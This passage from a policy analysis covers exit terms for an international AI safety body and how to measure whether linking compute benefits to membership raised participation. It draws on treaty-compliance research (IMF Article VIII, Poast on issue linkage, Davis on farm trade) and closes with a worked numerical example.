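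The possibility that members will withdraw is worth planning for. The United States announced in 2025 that it would leave the World Health Organization and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. In January 2026 President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 more bodies, according to the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The list includes the UN climate convention, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the International Renewable Energy Agency, but no body devoted to AI.

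The number makes the break look larger than it was. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that the United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations and only a handful were on the list. It stayed in the UN and the World Bank, where it has the most power, so it might also stay in an AI body it led. But its record with UNESCO shows how much can depend on who is president. The United States left under Ronald Reagan, returned in 2003, left again in 2018, returned in 2023, and is due to leave for a third time on 31 December 2026.

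Exit terms can reduce the harm from a withdrawal without forbidding it. Most organisations require six months to a year of notice, which gives members time to negotiate. An AI body could continue inspections during that period and require a departing state to return any chips it had received at a reduced price or keep them under inspection. The terms should prevent a state from keeping an advantage it gained through membership, but still allow it to leave, because a state that cannot predict how other members will vote in ten years may join only if it can withdraw.

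Suppliers need exit terms too. A government that provides hosted compute could be required to give a year's notice before withdrawing it and to put the cost of a year's replacement capacity in escrow. If it cut members off early, they could use the deposit to rent computing power elsewhere, provided another supplier had enough to spare.

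## Judging whether linkage raised participation

A government that has supplied an AI institution's members with compute for several years will want to know what it got in return. The number of members is easy to find, but it doesn't show how many states joined, or accepted deeper obligations, that would not have done so without the linkage. For membership, the effect is

effect of linkage = states that joined − states that would have joined without it

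Nobody can observe how many states joined a body because of its benefits. The number could be zero for a body with 60 members and 8 for a body with 12. Linkage can even reduce membership if the condition attached to a benefit drives away more states than the benefit attracts.

An analyst also has to specify the alternative to linkage. As in the example of states X and Y, it could be no benefits or unconditional benefits. Comparing linkage with no benefits measures the combined effect of the benefit and the condition, while comparing it with unconditional benefits measures only the effect of the condition. That effect may be smaller, because unconditional training might have led some states to adopt the rules anyway.

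### Why membership counts mislead

As with the NPT, states that join an agreement may already have intended to follow it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, illustrated the problem with a story about school orchestras. A school board member who supports cuts to music budgets counts the mistakes at concerts in her own district and in one that made no cuts. The orchestras make equally few, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, a high rate of compliance may show only that governments chose treaties that were easy to follow.

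SALT II, an arms control treaty the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, required both sides to reduce their missile launchers and bombers. But it let their total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent, in line with their existing plans, so either country could have complied fully without changing much.

Downs and colleagues proposed looking at an agreement's depth, meaning how far it requires members to depart from what they would otherwise have done. They suggested estimating what members would otherwise have done from either the situation when they signed or the earlier trend, which can give different answers. Suppose a state inspects 20 percent of its large AI training runs when it joins a safety body, and the share has been rising by 10 points a year. The body requires 50 percent within two years. The depth is 30 points measured from the share at signing, but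 only 10 measured from the trend, which would have brought the share to 40 percent anyway.

Both estimates are crude, and they can fail completely when a government's aims change. The arms treaties signed around the end of the Cold War seem to have required large changes from earlier Soviet behaviour, but the political system that produced that behaviour was disappearing.

### Breadth against depth

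An institution can gain members by weakening its rules. Downs and colleagues cite the Mediterranean Plan, an agreement to reduce marine pollution. Its negotiators reached consensus by removing any meaningful restrictions on dumping, and pollution increased. An institution can instead admit only states that will rarely need to break the rules, so that members can set and enforce stricter ones. This may be why many deeply cooperative institutions are small, but Downs and colleagues said they did not know whether states had to choose between deep cooperation and broad membership.

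Later research suggests that the trade-off between depth and participation depends on how negotiators design the agreement. Gilligan (2004) found that it disappeared in a model where members could set their policies at different levels. Bernauer and colleagues (2013) compared more than 200 global environmental treaties in *Is There a 'Depth Versus Participation' Dilemma in International Cooperation?* More specific obligations reduced participation, but monitoring and enforcement did not, and offers of assistance increased it substantially. The assistance result is encouraging for anyone planning to attach benefits to an AI body, although governments may offer assistance mainly in treaties they expect poorer countries to join, which would make it look more effective than it is.

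An analyst can compare a broad agreement with a deep one by adding up the changes in state conduct that each produces. If 30 states each change their conduct by 2 units, the total is 60. If 10 states each change theirs by 8, the total is 80. For AI, the analyst should also give more weight to states with more frontier development.

### The dispute over IMF commitments

Political scientists have argued over how to separate a treaty's effect from the reasons states had for signing it. In 2000 Beth Simmons studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. Members that accept this article promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. She found that members that had accepted it were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions than those that had not.

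von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, re-examined the data, which covered up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent about four years before they did so. The IMF generally urged countries to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions, so the change in policy came first.

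Von Stein then used a statistical model that allowed for unmeasured factors, such as a new government's belief in open markets. She estimated that selection accounted for 31 to 95 percent of the effect found by standard methods. The remaining effect was 13 points in the first year after a country lifted its restrictions and almost nothing afterwards. In her view, the article worked mainly as a screen, because qualifying for it took enough effort to deter governments that did not intend to comply.

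Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain states. A government might also lift its restrictions early because it plans to sign, which would make the early change partly an effect of the treaty. Simmons and Hopkins traced most of the gap between the two estimates to von Stein's other modelling choices, such as how she accounted for time. When they held those choices constant, correcting for selection reduced the estimate only from 16.4 to 12.9 points for countries one year past their last restriction.

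They also made their own estimate by matching, the method used for the best estimate of the NPT's effect. Of 66 countries that signed, they found similar non-signatories for between 42 and 47, depending on how they filled gaps in the data. They estimated that signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 17.7 percentage points that year and 24.2 points the next. The 95 percent intervals are wide. The first just includes zero, and the second runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points.

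Neither method is conclusive. Matching did not address von Stein's main concern, the unmeasured reasons for signing, and it left out about a third of the signatories because no other country resembled them closely enough. Von Stein's model depends on untestable assumptions about how those unmeasured reasons are distributed. The commitment probably had some effect, but it could have been small and brief.

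A study of linkage can miss its effect if the comparison starts too late. Suppose a state passes an AI licensing law two years before joining a safety body. Comparing the years just before and after it joined would show no change in its licensing law. But if the state passed the law because a provider had promised compute to future members, the linkage did have an effect. The comparison should therefore begin before the state learned of the offer.

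### Direct tests of linkage

The IMF studies examine how a commitment affected countries' behaviour, not what persuaded them to make it. Some of the best direct evidence on whether linkage produces agreements comes from military alliances. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) examines whether European states were more likely to form an alliance when one of them also offered trade cooperation. Lists of treaties include only the talks that succeeded, so Poast searched diplomatic histories for the ones that failed. His data cover 308 negotiations from 1815 to 1945, 127 of which ended without an alliance.

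In his dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, Poast matched alliance negotiations from 1860 to 1945 that included a trade offer with similar ones that did not. He found that an offer raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points. But historians may have left out offers that failed. If they recorded ten offers and eight led to alliances, the success rate would appear to be 80 percent. If they missed five failed offers, the true rate would be 8 out of 15, or 53 percent. After allowing for such omissions, Poast concluded that the effect was at most 23 points.

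Even that would be a large effect, but it rests on very few cases, since the full data set contains only 12 trade offers. Before 1860, when European governments valued free trade less, offers appeared to reduce the chance of agreement, though that sample was even smaller. Other influences on the talks also need to be considered. According to a review roundtable by ISSF, a forum for scholarship on international security, Poast later argued that alliance talks often failed when the parties' war plans were incompatible, especially if they had attractive outside options.

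Forecasts of an AI body's membership should not rely on the 23-point figure. Poast studied states that were already negotiating with each other, while an AI body also has to attract states that have shown no interest. An alliance negotiation also succeeds or fails as a whole, whereas a state that at first refuses to join a standing body can do so years later, once it has seen who else has joined and whether the provider delivers.

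In a second study, *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, Poast (2013) asked whether linkage made alliances more reliable. He looked at buffer states, which lie between two countries that are at war or recently were. Allies have reason to abandon such states because rivals often invade them. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer invasions, fewer attacks by third parties and fewer opportunistic violations by their allies than buffer states in other alliances. The trade provisions may have given allies more to lose by breaking their promises. But allies may also have offered trade mainly to the states they were most determined to defend. For AI, this evidence is relevant to whether a provider and its members will keep their promises, but it is much less relevant to how many states will join.

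Evidence on deeper obligations comes from farm trade. Davis (2004) analysed American negotiations with Japan and the EU from 1970 to 1999 in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*. Both opened their farm markets more when the institution hosting the talks formally tied agriculture to industrial goods. Her case studies suggest that the tie changed which interest groups lobbied their governments. In the 1970s trade round, by contrast, negotiators treated agriculture as a side issue and Europe refused to change its farm policy, according to *Agricultural Trade*, Schoppa's review of Davis's book on the subject.

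Linkage may not explain all of the difference. An earlier paper, *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (Davis 2001), examined legal framing as a second way the setting of a negotiation can promote liberalisation. All the governments in these talks also had long-standing trade relations and strong reasons to preserve them. Davis's findings are therefore most useful to an AI body that already has members and wants them to accept stricter rules, and less useful for attracting states that are still outside.

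### A procedure for AI bodies

An AI body can avoid some of these problems by collecting the right records from the start:

1. **Record refusals as well as signatures.** Before making any offers, the body should list every state that could join. It should then note which ones received an offer, what they decided and what reasons they gave. Otherwise a later researcher will have to reconstruct the failures from memoirs and leaks, as Poast did from histories.
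2. **Date each offer against each accession.** The most important date is when a government first heard of the offer, which may be months before any announcement. The record should also show when the government drafted its law, joined the body and received the benefit. The public membership counts for Pax Silica and WAICO do not show what each state had been offered beforehand.
3. **Compare similar states with and without the offer.** They should be alike in income, AI industry, alliances, existing laws and offers from rival bodies. If the provider can supply only half the eligible states in the first year, it could draw lots to decide which go first. Governments may object to a lottery, in which case a published income limit would allow a comparison of states just above and just below it.
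4. **Measure changes in law and conduct.** The body should count inspections, licences refused and regulators' staff, and do the same for non-members, because a state may adopt the rules without joining.

It also matters which conduct is measured. Downs and colleagues describe how governments tried from 1954 to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, with little success. From 1978 they required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain ships that lacked the right certificate, after which compliance became almost perfect. An AI body will likewise get better data from the number of chips in a data centre than from a government's statement that its developers are being careful.

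Even with good records, evaluators can misjudge the effect of offers if those offers change the behaviour of states that have not yet received one. A state that was about to join may hold back once it sees others rewarded for joining, then join after receiving its own offer. The offer appears to have worked, although the prospect of it only delayed the state's decision. Evaluators can also underestimate the effect if one state joins because of an offer and its neighbours follow without one, because the group without offers then looks more willing to join than it would otherwise have been.

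The provider's choice of targets can bias the comparison in either direction. Officials who want quick successes will make offers to states that are nearly ready to join, and the offers will seem more effective than they are. If officials concentrate on the most reluctant states, the offers will seem less effective than they are.

### An example with 40 members

Suppose an AI safety body has 40 members. Twenty-five had adopted its rules before a compute provider made any offers. Another 10 joined after they were offered compute and then adopted the rules. The remaining 5 joined without an offer and never implemented the rules.

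The body could truthfully announce that it has 40 members and that 35 of them follow its rules. But those figures are compatible with a wide range of effects:

| What linkage may have changed | Smallest effect | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Membership, if only the 10 states with offers expected compute | 0 | 10 |
| Membership, if the other 30 also joined in the hope of compute | 0 | 40 |
| Adoption of the rules | 0 | 10 |

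The smallest effect is zero because all ten states might have joined and adopted the rules anyway. The largest effect on membership could be 40, because a state that already follows the rules may still have no other reason to join. The effect on adoption cannot exceed 10, since 25 states adopted the rules before the offers and 5 never did. If, according to a record of refusals, three states would have joined but stayed away because of the condition, both ends of each membership range fall by 3.

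Dated records can narrow the estimate of how many states adopted the rules because of the linkage. Suppose three of the ten states had introduced their laws in parliament before they heard of the offer and would have passed them anyway, and two others passed laws that would take effect only when the compute arrived. The linkage then changed the rules in at least 2 states and at most 7.

A comparison group gives a separate estimate of linkage's effect on participation. Suppose the provider made its offer to 20 states. Ten joined and adopted the rules, and the other 10 did neither. Among 20 similar states that received no offer, 5 joined but never implemented the rules, and 4 others adopted the rules without joining.

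| | 20 states with an offer | 20 states without an offer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Adopted the rules | 10 | 4 | 6 |

The best estimate is that the offer led 6 more states to adopt the rules. Because there are so few states, the usual 95 percent interval runs from about 0 to 12, which is wider than the range of 2 to 7 from the dated records. For a body this small, knowing when and why each government acted may be more useful than a statistical test.

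The range also implies a cost for each change. If the provider gave compute worth $50 million to each of the ten states, it spent $500 million, or between $71 million and $250 million for each state that changed its rules. If it had to give the same amount to all 40 members, the total would be $2 billion, and each change would cost between $286 million and $1 billion. Paying only the ten would be cheaper, but the 25 states that acted first could fairly complain that the body was rewarding states for waiting.
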